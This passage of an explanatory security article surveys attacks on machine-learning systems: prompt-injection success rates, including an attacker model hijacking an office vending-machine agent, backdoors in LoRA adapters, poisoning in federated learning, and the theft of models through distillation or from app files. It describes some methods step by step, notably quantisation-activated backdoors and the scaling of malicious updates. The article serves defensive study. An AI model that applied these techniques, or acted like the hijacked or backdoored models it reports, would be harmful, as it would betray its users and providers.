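| GPT-6 Luna | No | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | No | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | No | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Yes | 61.9% | 82.3% |

The low figures for Gemini and GLM may not last. Meta's Muse Spark looked similarly resistant until the attacker trained against it. The improved attacker also succeeded within ten tries in 73.9% of tests against the next version, Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant.

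Extra tries help the attacker less than they would if each try had an independent chance of success. At 18.3% per try, ten independent tries against GPT-5.6 Terra would succeed at least once about 87% of the time (1 − 0.817¹⁰). The measured rate was 45.0%, so successes must cluster in some tests, while every attempt fails in others.

Developers' own figures look much better. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker used in training GPT-5.6. The largest improvement it reports is for GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on only 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections, meaning those in the user's own message. That figure measures resistance to an attacker whose methods the model was trained against. Yin and colleagues tested other GPT-5.6 models with a different attacker and with injections hidden in outside content, so the two results do not contradict each other.

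GPT-Red also attacked a working vending machine in OpenAI's office that was run by an AI agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 as well, and cancelled another customer's order. A hijacked review summariser with no tools could only have produced a bad summary.

A general model can also be safer in a restricted setting. VentureBeat reports that 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, all failed in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic says its later Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark.

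### The missing comparison

None of these experiments shows whether a narrow model is safer than a well-defended general one. The Jatmo studies compared narrow models with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had no comparable defence, and neither study trained an attacker against the narrow models. SecOPD and the commercial models were tested on different tasks and faced much stronger attacks, so the difference between Jatmo's 0.5% and SecOPD's 87.1% mostly reflects the stronger attacks.

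A fair test would start from one recent base model. Researchers would fine-tune one copy directly on a task, instruction-tune a second copy before fine-tuning it on the same task, and give a third both instruction tuning and a defence such as SecOPD. They would then train a separate attacker against each copy with equal effort. Comparing the first two copies would also separate the effect of narrow training from the effect of skipping instruction tuning.

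### Many adapters on one base model

Developers who want several narrow models do not have to store a full copy for each. They can freeze one base model and train a small adapter for every task. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a weight matrix W with:

W′ = W + BA

Only the thin matrices B and A change during training. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 8, W contains about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter contains 65,536, about 0.4% as many. Suri and McCrae trained their narrow summarisers with adapters, so a developer could in principle keep one base model and add a Jatmo-style adapter for each instruction.

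Adapters isolate tasks better than a jointly trained encoder does. If the doorbell maker trains one adapter to read parcel labels and another to summarise the day's alerts, poisoned labels in the first adapter's training data can change only that adapter. If the application's code chooses the adapter, text on a parcel cannot make the model switch to the other one. The text might still redirect the model within its task, because an adapter on an instruction-tuned base model probably preserves much of that model's instruction-following.

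The isolation also depends on a trustworthy base model. Every request passes through the base, so a backdoor in it could affect all the tasks. Training a clean adapter may not remove the backdoor, as happened with the emotion backdoor in the speech model. Customers who share a base model on one server may also leak information to each other through timing.

A malicious adapter affects only the requests that use it, but adapters spread easily. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public sites host hundreds of thousands of them, and users often deploy one after only a quick check. The paper shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant a backdoor in an adapter. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes how to add a backdoor to someone else's published adapter using synthetic examples, so an attacker may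 not need the original training data.

Combining adapters removes the isolation. The 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes LoRATK, an attack in which the attacker trains one backdoored adapter and fuses it with popular, useful ones. The fused adapters still perform their advertised tasks well, so users have a reason to download them. As with merged models, testing only those tasks would miss the backdoor.

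*LoRA-Patch* (2026) repairs a backdoored adapter without changing the base model. It reports that a backdoor distorts the directions of the adapter's weights relative to those of the base, and it realigns the two layer by layer. Building a patch takes under 20 seconds, and the method outperformed earlier defences against five attacks on three models. Because it uses the base as its reference, it would not help if the base itself had the backdoor.

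Defences against prompt injection can also be adapters. SecOPD trains an adapter and leaves the rest of Qwen3.6-27B unchanged. A developer who replaces that adapter with a task adapter loses the protection, and one who combines the two would have to test whether the protection still works.

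## Poisoning by participating devices and backdoors activated by compression

Developers usually test a model before release, but it may change afterwards. In some systems, customers' devices help retrain the model and send their changes to the provider's server. In others, someone compresses the finished model to fit on a device. An attacker can exploit either step without breaking into the provider's data centre.

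### A round of federated learning

With federated learning, a doorbell maker can train on its customers' videos without collecting them. Each round has four steps:

1. The server picks some of the devices, called clients, and sends them the current model G.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data.
3. Each client sends back an update Δ_i, which is its trained parameters minus G.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to G.

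Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, write the last step as:

G_new = G + Σ w_i · Δ_i

The weight w_i is client i's share of the training data used in that round.

The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of poisoning. In data poisoning, a client trains on bad examples. An outsider, such as a visitor who controls what the doorbell films, can cause this. In model poisoning, a participating client sends a false update.

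Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data each propose a change to one parameter. Nine honest clients send 0.06, 0.07 and so on up to 0.14, which average 0.10. An attacker controls the tenth and wants to change the parameter by −0.5. If the tenth client sends −0.5, the overall average is 0.04 and the attack achieves little. If it multiplies its update by ten and sends −5, the average becomes (0.90 − 5)/10 = −0.41, close to what the attacker wanted. The client could instead claim to have ten times as much data as each of the others. If the server weights updates by the amount of data reported, even the unscaled −0.5 produces an average of −0.22.

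### Limiting updates and hiding them

The simplest defence is for the server to clip each update to a maximum length C:

Δ_i ← Δ_i · min(1, C/‖Δ_i‖)

With C = 0.2, the attacker's −5 becomes −0.2 and the average is 0.07. The server could instead take the median, which is 0.095 no matter how far the attacker's number is below the others. Krum, a related rule, selects the update closest to its neighbours.

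These rules work less well against an attacker who stays within the normal range. Suppose three of the ten clients are malicious and all send 0.06, while the other seven send 0.06 to 0.12. No value stands out, but the median is 0.075 instead of 0.09, and such shifts can add up over many rounds. *FedGuard*'s (2025) tests include two subtle attacks, one that adds a little noise to the parameters and one that scales them down to get past robust aggregation. Medians can also suppress honest clients whose data are unusual, such as a household whose visitors look different from most other households' visitors.

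All these defences require the server to see each update, but secure aggregation hides individual updates because they can reveal private training data. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each masked update looks random, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds the updates together. In the example with the scaled update, the server would learn only that the ten updates add up to −4.1. That total is suspicious, but the server could not tell which client caused it or take the median of the updates.

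This rules out defences such as *FedNIA* (2025), which assumes that most clients are honest and requires the server to evaluate every client's model before averaging. Asking clients to clip their own updates does not help, because a malicious client can skip that step. The server needs either a cryptographic proof that each hidden update is within the clipping limit or a way to compare updates while they remain encrypted, and both require extra computation.

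In practice, many platforms offer neither protection. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms, nine of them from companies. Only three of the 14 list a robust aggregation rule such as Krum. Only four of the nine company platforms list secure aggregation, so Chen and colleagues argue that attackers cannot count on it to hide their scaled updates. But three of the other five offer different cryptographic methods that can also hide individual updates, so inspection of updates may be less common than their argument suggests.

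### How many malicious clients an attack needs

Poisoning attacks can greatly reduce a model's accuracy when client updates are combined by plain averaging. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack that steers the model towards an accuracy chosen by the attacker. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 66.59% without an attack to 30.71% when the target was 30%. Four other attacks reduced it to between 31.57% and 43.73%. In a separate test, the paper's attack remained effective as the share of malicious clients varied from 5% to 20%.

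*XFED* (2026) simulates a larger system with 10,000 clients, and the server picks 1% of them at random in each round. The share of malicious clients ranges from 1% to 30%, which means the attacker controls between 100 and 3,000 clients. Under plain averaging, the damage grows with that share until the model is nearly unusable. At 1%, each round includes one malicious client on average, but just over a third of rounds include none.

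Chen and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to control 1% to 10% of devices and unrealistic to control 20% to 50%, because breaking into many devices is expensive. Random client selection also makes coordinated attacks difficult. If the server picks ten of 100 clients for a round, an attacker must control about 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance that at least four of them are picked.

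They tested six backdoor attacks with 100 clients and random client selection. They did not use scaling because they found that it significantly reduces accuracy on clean data. When clients had similar data, equal hardware and reliable connections, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets. When the differences between clients were more realistic, success depended on the attack and the data. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, one attack stayed effective while three others achieved much less. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, one attack often succeeded at a particular share of malicious clients, but accuracy on clean data collapsed at that same share, so the provider would probably have noticed. Several attacks still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles.

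Compromising even 1% of the devices in a consumer service may be difficult. If a million doorbells take part, an attacker would need to control 10,000 of them, although a flaw in their shared software could give access to many at once. In a federation of ten hospitals, one dishonest member is 10% of the participants.

### Personal heads on a shared encoder

In federated multi-task learning with personal heads, a malicious client cannot directly change another household's head or see the names it uses. But every household receives the poisoned encoder, and a backdoor in it may survive training on clean data, as the emotion backdoor in the speech model did. The attacker may not be able to choose which name a trigger produces in another home, but can still make the encoder represent faces unreliably.

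Ditto, a method that Alibaba's federated platform offers, gives each client a complete personal model v as well as the shared model w. The client minimises:

F(v) + (λ/2) · ‖v − w‖²

F is the loss on the client's own data, and λ sets how strongly the personal model is tied to the shared one. For a single parameter, suppose F(v) = (h/2)(v − a)², where a is the best value for the client's data and h measures how much those data constrain it. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

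v = (h·a + λ·w)/(h + λ)

If attackers shift w, v shifts by λ/(h + λ) times as much. With h = 1 and λ = 0.1, this is about 9%, so the personal model is largely unaffected by an attack that makes the shared model inaccurate. But if the client's data never contain the attacker's trigger, they may barely constrain the parameters that respond to it. For those parameters, h would be close to 0 and v close to w, so the personal model would inherit the backdoor. Chen and colleagues tested only plain averaging, so their results do not show how large either effect is in practice.

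*FedMTL*, by Sen and Borcea, lets clients train different sets of tasks. When the server builds a client's personalised model, it weights another client's parameters by the similarity between the two clients' heads, multiplied by the amount of data. It ignores clients whose similarity score falls below a threshold. This could exclude a client with unusual heads, but the score does not cover the shared layers, so a malicious client could send normal heads with a poisoned encoder.

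Because the server has to compare parameters, Sen and Borcea also built a version that compares them under encryption, with the same accuracy as the unencrypted one. This version partly resolves the conflict between hiding updates and inspecting them, although they designed the comparison for personalisation rather than for catching attackers.

### How rounding can hide a backdoor

A backdoor can also appear when a model moves from the cloud to a device. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, for example 4 or 8 instead of 16 or 32. Simple methods split the parameters into blocks, divide each parameter by the largest absolute value in its block, and round the result to the nearest value on a fixed list.

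Suppose the list is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A block contains one weight of 1 and three weights of 0.3, so s = 1, and each 0.3 becomes 0.5. Compression raises the sum of the three smaller weights from 0.9 to 1.5. If part of the network switches on when this sum exceeds 1.2, it is off at full precision and on after compression.

Rounding also lets an attacker change a model's weights without affecting the compressed model. In this block, for example, any weight between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes 0.5. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) describes backdoors that only quantisation activates, including some that an attacker plants through federated updates. A malicious device could therefore poison a shared model so that it misbehaves only after the provider compresses it for other devices.

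Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, brought the idea to language models. Their attacker:

1. trains a model to misbehave both before and after quantisation;
2. calculates the range within which each weight can change without rounding differently;
3. trains the full-precision model to behave well, moving any weight that leaves its range back inside.

The attacker also keeps the largest weight in each block fixed, so s does not change. Three common formats allow different ranges, but keeping the weights where those ranges overlap makes the attack work on all three. The attacker then publishes the full-precision model, which passes ordinary tests, and waits for users to compress it.

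This method needs exact ranges, which are impractical to calculate for GGUF, a family of formats used by the popular programs ollama and llama.cpp. The most widely used GGUF formats adjust the scale to fit all the weights in a block, so changing one weight can affect how the others round. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) used approximate ranges, letting each weight move only between its original value and its rounded one. This preserved most of the compressed weights. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) describes a later attack, ACL, on simpler formats. The ACL figures below are averages over three formats, from tests by Seo, Park and Park (2026) in *ReQOR*.

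| Attack | Model | What the test measured | Full precision | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ranges, 8-bit | StarCoder-3b | Code without known vulnerabilities | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| Exact ranges, 4-bit | Gemma-2b | Answers mentioning McDonald's | 0.13% | 74.7% |
| GGUF, 4-bit | Llama 3.1 8B | Code without known vulnerabilities | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| GGUF, 4-bit | Llama 3.1 8B | Answers mentioning McDonald's | 0.6% | 86.9% |
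| GGUF, 4-bit | Qwen2.5-3B | Successful jailbreaks | 8.0% | 93.7% |
| ACL | Gemma-2-2B | Refusals of harmless requests | 0.45% | 100% |

The original StarCoder-3b wrote secure code only 70.5% of the time, so until the attacked version was compressed, it looked safer than the original.

Attacks on agents are harder to hide. *AGENTQ* (2026) reports that when the earlier attack was applied to a tool-using model, the compressed model made an average of 4.9 tool calls where one was expected. The paper's own attack reduced the average to 1.8, which is closer to normal behavior.

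The attacker may not need to supply the main model. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, trained small adapters that respond to the rounding errors in someone else's trustworthy base model. With the base model at full precision, an adapter for a content filter wrongly approved 7.33% of the requests the attacker targeted, the same as a harmless adapter. When the base model was compressed with any of five 4-bit methods, the adapter approved between 47.67% and 94.00%. The attack also succeeded 40% to 78% of the time on 4-bit tools not used in training, but only 12% to 16% of the time on an 8-bit version.

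### Removing backdoors from compressed models

Adding random noise to the weights before quantisation moves some of them into neighbouring ranges, which can break the backdoor. In the 2024 study, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of secure code written by an attacked 8-bit Phi-2 model from 18.5% to 97.5%. A standard deviation of 0.0001 raised it only to 32.6%, and one of 0.01 cut the compressed model's score on a programming test from 43.6% to 13.8%. The GGUF study found that the best amount of noise differs between models.

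Noise is much less effective against *Widening the Gap*, an attack that plants extremely large weights. If the attacker adds a weight of 10 to the block in the earlier example, the available values become −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10, so every weight between −2.5 and 2.5 rounds to 0. In tests by Seo and colleagues, the attack never succeeded at full precision. After compression, it succeeded 68.17% of the time without noise and 58.67% with noise.

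*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes another defence, QVec, which subtracts from the weights the change that quantisation makes to them. In Seo and colleagues' tests, it worked well against ACL and two similar attacks but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 5 to 11 percentage points. The attack with large weights still succeeded 65.58% of the time.

Seo and colleagues' defence, ReQOR, gives the full-precision and compressed versions of each layer the same input and compares their outputs. It finds the main directions in which the outputs differ and adds a small correction that restores the full-precision result in those directions. ReQOR needs 50 ordinary prompts and no knowledge of the attack. The complete correction reduced the success rate of the attack with large weights from 68.17% to 0.33%. However, in their memory tests it increased the average model size from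 2.81 to 4.90 GiB, undoing much of the compression. A smaller correction kept the average size to 2.90 GiB but left a success rate of 6.92%. An attacker who knows about ReQOR might design a backdoor that barely affects the outputs on ordinary prompts, but Seo and colleagues did not test this.

Li and colleagues propose testing the same model before and after compression. For each group of test questions, they calculate:

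H = (answers right before compression but wrong after) / (all questions in the group)

The test rejects the model if H exceeds a limit in any group. With 60 questions per group, it caught the malicious adapters 99% to 100% of the time and rejected harmless ones at most 4% of the time. However, its reliability depends on which questions are asked. The limit for the content filter was 12.5%, so if the attacker had targeted a topic that made up only 5% of the questions about unsafe content, the adapter could have answered every question on that topic incorrectly and still passed.

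When the test finds a problem, the developer can train the adapter further on the compressed base. In Li and colleagues' study, doing this with up to 256 trusted examples reduced the attack's average success rate to below 6% on all three tasks.

### Replacing a bad model

A provider that finds a backdoor in a cloud model can switch all its customers to a clean version at once, if it has one. After a federated attack, it may have to return to a version from before the malicious updates and lose the training that honest devices have contributed since. FedRecover is a method for reconstructing a clean model from stored updates. Chen and colleagues note that it works well on simple image datasets such as MNIST but less well on harder ones. If secure aggregation has hidden the individual updates, the provider also has no record of which ones to leave out.

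Devices take longer to repair because an offline doorbell keeps the bad model until it reconnects. Someone with physical access may also have altered its files. Signed updates protect against altered files. The provider signs a short fingerprint of the model file with a private key. The doorbell checks the signature with the matching public key before installing the file, and the check fails if even one parameter has changed.

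A provider can unknowingly sign a poisoned model, so a valid signature does not show that a model is safe. An old version with a known backdoor also keeps its valid signature, so the doorbell needs to reject version numbers lower than its current one and store that number where an attacker cannot reset it. Secure boot, which checks software each time the device starts, can also detect changes made after installation if it covers the model file.

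*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey of AI on microcontrollers, which found secure boot practical but TLS, the usual encryption for internet connections, too demanding. If an update is sent without encryption, a signature can still reveal tampering, but anyone who intercepts the update could copy the model.

The provider should test and sign the exact compressed file that each device will run. GGUF users often download files compressed by a third party, and a signature on the original model would not cover those files. Each 4-bit version also needs its own test. Li and colleagues compressed the same base model four times with one 4-bit method, changing only the sample text used to tune the compression. The same malicious adapter, which made the model call the wrong function, succeeded between 32.8% and 96.8% of the time, depending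 on the version. If the doorbell maker sells three doorbells with different chips and compresses the network differently for each, it needs to test all three files, and test them again whenever it changes the compression settings.

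## Copying a model through a cloud interface or from a device

Signed updates prevent an attacker from replacing a doorbell's model, but not from copying it. If the model runs on the doorbell, an attacker can try to copy its file from the doorbell's memory. If it runs in the cloud, an attacker can only send inputs and collect answers, although for some models enough answers allow the attacker to reproduce the model.

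### Solving for the parameters

A linear model with d inputs calculates:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b

The model has d + 1 unknown numbers, the d weights and the constant b. Each answer gives the attacker one linear equation in these unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries determine the whole model.

Suppose a lender scores applicants by income and debt. The input (0, 0) returns 5, so b = 5. The input (1, 0) returns 7, so the weight on income is 2. The input (0, 1) returns 2, so the weight on debt is −3. The attacker has recovered a model with two inputs in three queries. If they had sent (2, 0) as the last query, they would have learned nothing new about income and nothing about debt.

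Many classifiers pass this score through a logistic function and return a probability p, but an attacker can recover the score by computing ln(p/(1 − p)).

The last layer of a language model is usually linear. It multiplies the model's final representation h, a list of n numbers, by a matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has far more than n tokens, but every list of scores is a combination of the same n columns of W. An attacker who collects more than n lists will find only n independent ones, which reveals n. The lists also reveal W, up to a change of coordinates.

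In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found that their hidden dimensions (the lengths of their internal vectors) were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5-Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. The attack did not recover the other layers, which hold most of the parameters. It relied on features that let users raise the scores of chosen tokens and see the resulting probabilities. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

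### Training on the answers

Most attackers don't need the exact parameters. They want a model that gives similar answers, and they can train one. Zhao and colleagues describe the procedure for a target model M. The attacker chooses N inputs within their query budget, records M's answers, and trains a substitute f′ to minimise:

Σ ℓ(f′(x_i), M(x_i))

Copying a model through its interface is ordinary training with the target's answers as the labels. Developers call this distillation, with the target as the teacher and the copy as the student. Piet and colleagues used it legitimately to train their narrow Jatmo models on data generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

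Detailed answers make copying easier. A face recogniser that returns "Anna 62%, Maria 35%" reveals more than one that returns only "Anna", because the percentages show that the two women look alike to the model. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review of model extraction that also retests published methods, cites early evidence that extraction still works when the model returns only labels, such as "Anna". A multi-task model gives the attacker several labels for each query.

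Nayan and colleagues also repeated the original experiment for ML-Doctor, a toolkit that trains substitute models, and reached 92% to 94% accuracy. That experiment uses standard research datasets and gives the attacker data similar to the target's training data. ML-Doctor could not load any of the eight suitable models they had collected from real apps.

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who roughly replicated GPT-3.5's performance with minimal resources. Companies have since reported copying of language models on a much larger scale.

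### The 2026 dispute over distillation

Distilling a model is not illegal in itself, and AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. It describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then used these examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. According to a former Alibaba engineer, the method is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer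 once and can then reuse it.

In February 2026, American companies described covert attempts to copy their models. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Google described a smaller campaign of over 100,000 prompts, apparently meant to replicate Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

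The US government took up the complaint in an April White House memo that accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories.

In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's account, and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique but called it the "critical core" of these companies' development. They also argued that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the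 data DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in January 2025. At most, those two models could have helped to train later versions.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral and common technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. According to a US official quoted by AsiaOne, they were open to acting where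 it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

The ministry is right that the technique is standard, but it does not address the complaint about fraudulent accounts. A company using a standard method can still break the terms under which it obtained the data.

People also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. The same US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as calling theft through distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

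The published figures cannot settle this because they count requests, and the number of requests is a poor measure of how much a student model improved. The Shanghai researchers thought 5,000 well-chosen answers were worth training on, so DeepSeek's 150,000 requests could have mattered more than MiniMax's 13 million. A proper test would train the same model with and without the American models' answers, but only the developers have what they need to run it. Both sides also have something to gain. Anthropic, for example, cites its findings to support the chip export controls it already favoured.

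### Limiting and watching queries

The simplest safeguard is to limit how many queries each customer can send. Copying a linear model with 300 inputs takes 301 queries, so with a limit of 100 a day, someone could finish on the fourth day. A limit is a bigger obstacle to someone who needs millions of answers, but they can open more accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic reported averaged only about 670 requests per account. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

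Providers can also look for unusual queries. PRADA, an early monitoring system, raises an alarm when the distribution of a customer's queries looks abnormal, and in many of its developers' tests it caught every attack. Later attackers got past this kind of monitoring by querying with ordinary public data. Nayan and colleagues conclude that providers will struggle to define normal use completely and accurately.

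Anthropic looks for copying by comparing accounts with each other. Tens of thousands of variations on a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst are suspicious when they come from hundreds of coordinated accounts, even though one such prompt is unremarkable. This method suits a general-purpose model with many customers. The doorbell's maker would find it harder to tell coordinated copying from normal traffic, because its cameras all send similar requests all day.

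### Making the answers less useful

A provider that cannot identify which users are copying its model can give all users less detailed outputs. For example, rounding probabilities to two decimal places makes the lender's model slightly harder to copy. Rounding shifts the recovered score by at most about 0.02 when p is close to 0.5, but the shift can be more than 0.5 when p is close to 0.99. An attacker can respond by choosing inputs with probabilities near 0.5 and sending a few extra queries to average out the error.

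Stronger defences deliberately change the answers. Zhao and colleagues express the aim as an optimisation problem. The provider replaces M(x) with an altered answer M_def(x), chosen to:

maximise E[ℓ(M′(x), M(x))] over all queries, subject to E[ℓ(M_def(x), M(x))] ≤ ε over legitimate queries

M′ is the copy that the attacker trains on the altered answers. The defender wants M′ to be as wrong as possible while honest customers lose no more than ε. This is easy if attackers and customers send different inputs and close to impossible if they send the same ones.

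Adaptive Misinformation, a defense against copying, answers familiar inputs correctly and gives misleading answers to unfamiliar ones, which reduced one copy's accuracy to 14.3%. Prediction Poisoning alters the returned probabilities to push the copy's training in the wrong direction. It lowered copies' accuracy by up to 65% and the original model's by 1% to 2%. When Nayan and colleagues repeated tests of both defenses on standard datasets, the protected models lost less than 1% in accuracy. They could not load models from real apps into either system, and they warn that an attacker who adapts may get past Adaptive Misinformation.

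The September advisory recommends the same approach for language models. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) explains that the agencies want providers to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers without telling them. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then receive worse answers and have no way of knowing. Actual distillers may notice anyway, since NSA, CISA and FBI also report that Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures.

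Watermarks may help to prove that a model was copied, though they do not prevent copying. To add one, the owner trains the model to give arbitrary answers to a few secret inputs. With 20 secret images and ten possible labels, an unrelated model should match about two of the owner's labels by chance, so a suspect model that matches 15 is very probably a copy.

Watermarking works best against someone who has stolen the model file, because the watermark is in the parameters. A copy trained on answers to ordinary queries may not learn the watermark, because those queries may include nothing like the secret images. A thief can also weaken a watermark by training the stolen model further. To check for the watermark, the owner has to find the suspect model and query it, which is difficult if a competitor uses it only internally.

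### Reading the file from an app

None of these safeguards stops someone who can read the model directly. Anyone can download an Android app and unpack its files with free tools, and the model is often one of those files. Getting a model out of a smart doorbell takes more work, because the attacker first needs the firmware or access to the memory chip.

Nayan and colleagues collected about 210,000 Android apps published since 2020 and found 16,500 models in them, of which about 3,000 were distinct. They could read 48.81% of all the models and 33.83% of the distinct ones without breaking protection. These figures imply that each unprotected model appeared about eight times on average and each protected one about four times. Some of the widely shared models are probably public ones that nobody wanted to hide, so the percentages overstate how many valuable models are exposed.

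Protection does not seem to be improving. A 2019 survey found 211 models in 16,500 apps. Of those models, 39.2% had some obfuscation and 19.2% were encrypted. A later survey of three app stores found that 34% to 76% of models had no protection at all. In Nayan and colleagues' data, the share of models they could read rose between 2020 and 2023. They suggest that developers lack suitable tools. They attribute this to many protections working only with one company's products, and to researchers concentrating on the TensorFlow framework, which accounted for only about 7% of the models in their data.

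The table shows how the methods they tested performed in their original settings and on models from real apps.

| Method | Original setting | Models from real apps |
|---|---|---|
| ModelXray, which reads model files from app packages | 34% to 76% of models unprotected | Read 48.81% of models |
| ModelXtractor, which reads models from memory | Worked despite three layers of encryption | Recovered none of 10 usefully |
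| DeepSniffer, which infers a model's structure from memory traffic | Results reproduced | Failed because of incompatible logs |
| ML-Doctor, which trains substitutes | 92% to 94% accuracy | Loaded none of 8 |
| AES, a standard encryption method | Encrypts TensorFlow files | Worked on all 5 files tested |
| Prediction Poisoning and Adaptive Misinformation | Made copies less accurate | Files did not load |

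Only the simplest attack and the simplest defence worked on real apps. However, several of the failures came from problems with old software and file formats that a determined thief could fix, so they do not show that the attacks are impossible.

### The moment of decryption

With encryption at rest, the developer encrypts the model file before publishing the app, and the app decrypts it when it needs the model. Decryption is fast; Nayan and colleagues decrypted a one-megabyte file in 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone. Encryption also prevents the kind of mass collection that produced the figures above, because a thief can no longer download thousands of apps and read the models directly from them.

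An app with an encrypted model still needs the key to run it. Earlier researchers found apps that packaged the key with the encrypted model, so anyone who unpacked the app had both. Even if the key is stored somewhere safer, an ordinary processor cannot calculate with encrypted parameters, so at some point the app loads the decrypted model into the phone's memory. An attacker who controls the phone can start the app, wait for this moment and copy the model from memory.

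ModelXtractor automates part of this process, but Nayan and colleagues recovered none of the ten encrypted models they selected in a complete, useful form. Some apps resisted the tool that inspects them as they run. Others never started the model, because they first required a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account. The tool also had trouble locating where a model began and ended in memory.

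The tool DeMistify avoids the last problem by leaving the model in the app. It finds the parts of the app that load and run the model, then generates a script that makes the app run them on demand. The review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues reports that DeMistify reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.73%), despite encryption, obfuscation and licence checks. The attacker can use the model without paying for it, but doesn't necessarily get a separate copy of its parameters. The review covers research up to December 2025, but DeMistify and the other recent app studies in it date from 2024, so today's rate may be different.

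Trusted execution environments try to close this gap by keeping the decrypted model where the rest of the phone cannot read it.

### What obfuscation hides

Obfuscation leaves the model usable but makes it harder to understand. Developers can strip the names from its layers, convert it into program code, or make it give wrong answers unless it receives a secret input. Compiling a model to run faster has a similar effect. The compiler merges layers, and the compiled model often lacks the code for calculating gradients, so an attacker can run it but cannot directly use white-box methods on it.

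Several tools can reverse the compilation or conversion that prepares a model for a device. REDLC uses neural networks to recognise the original operations in compiled code, and it recovered 18 common models with 99% accuracy. A model with an unusual design might be harder to recover. REOM converts models from TensorFlow Lite, a format for phones, into a form with working gradients. It succeeded on 92.6% of 244 models from real apps.

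In tests described by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, adversarial examples made with gradients recovered through REOM succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for black-box methods. A developer who tested only black-box attacks on the compiled model would have seriously underestimated the danger.

### What a stolen copy enables

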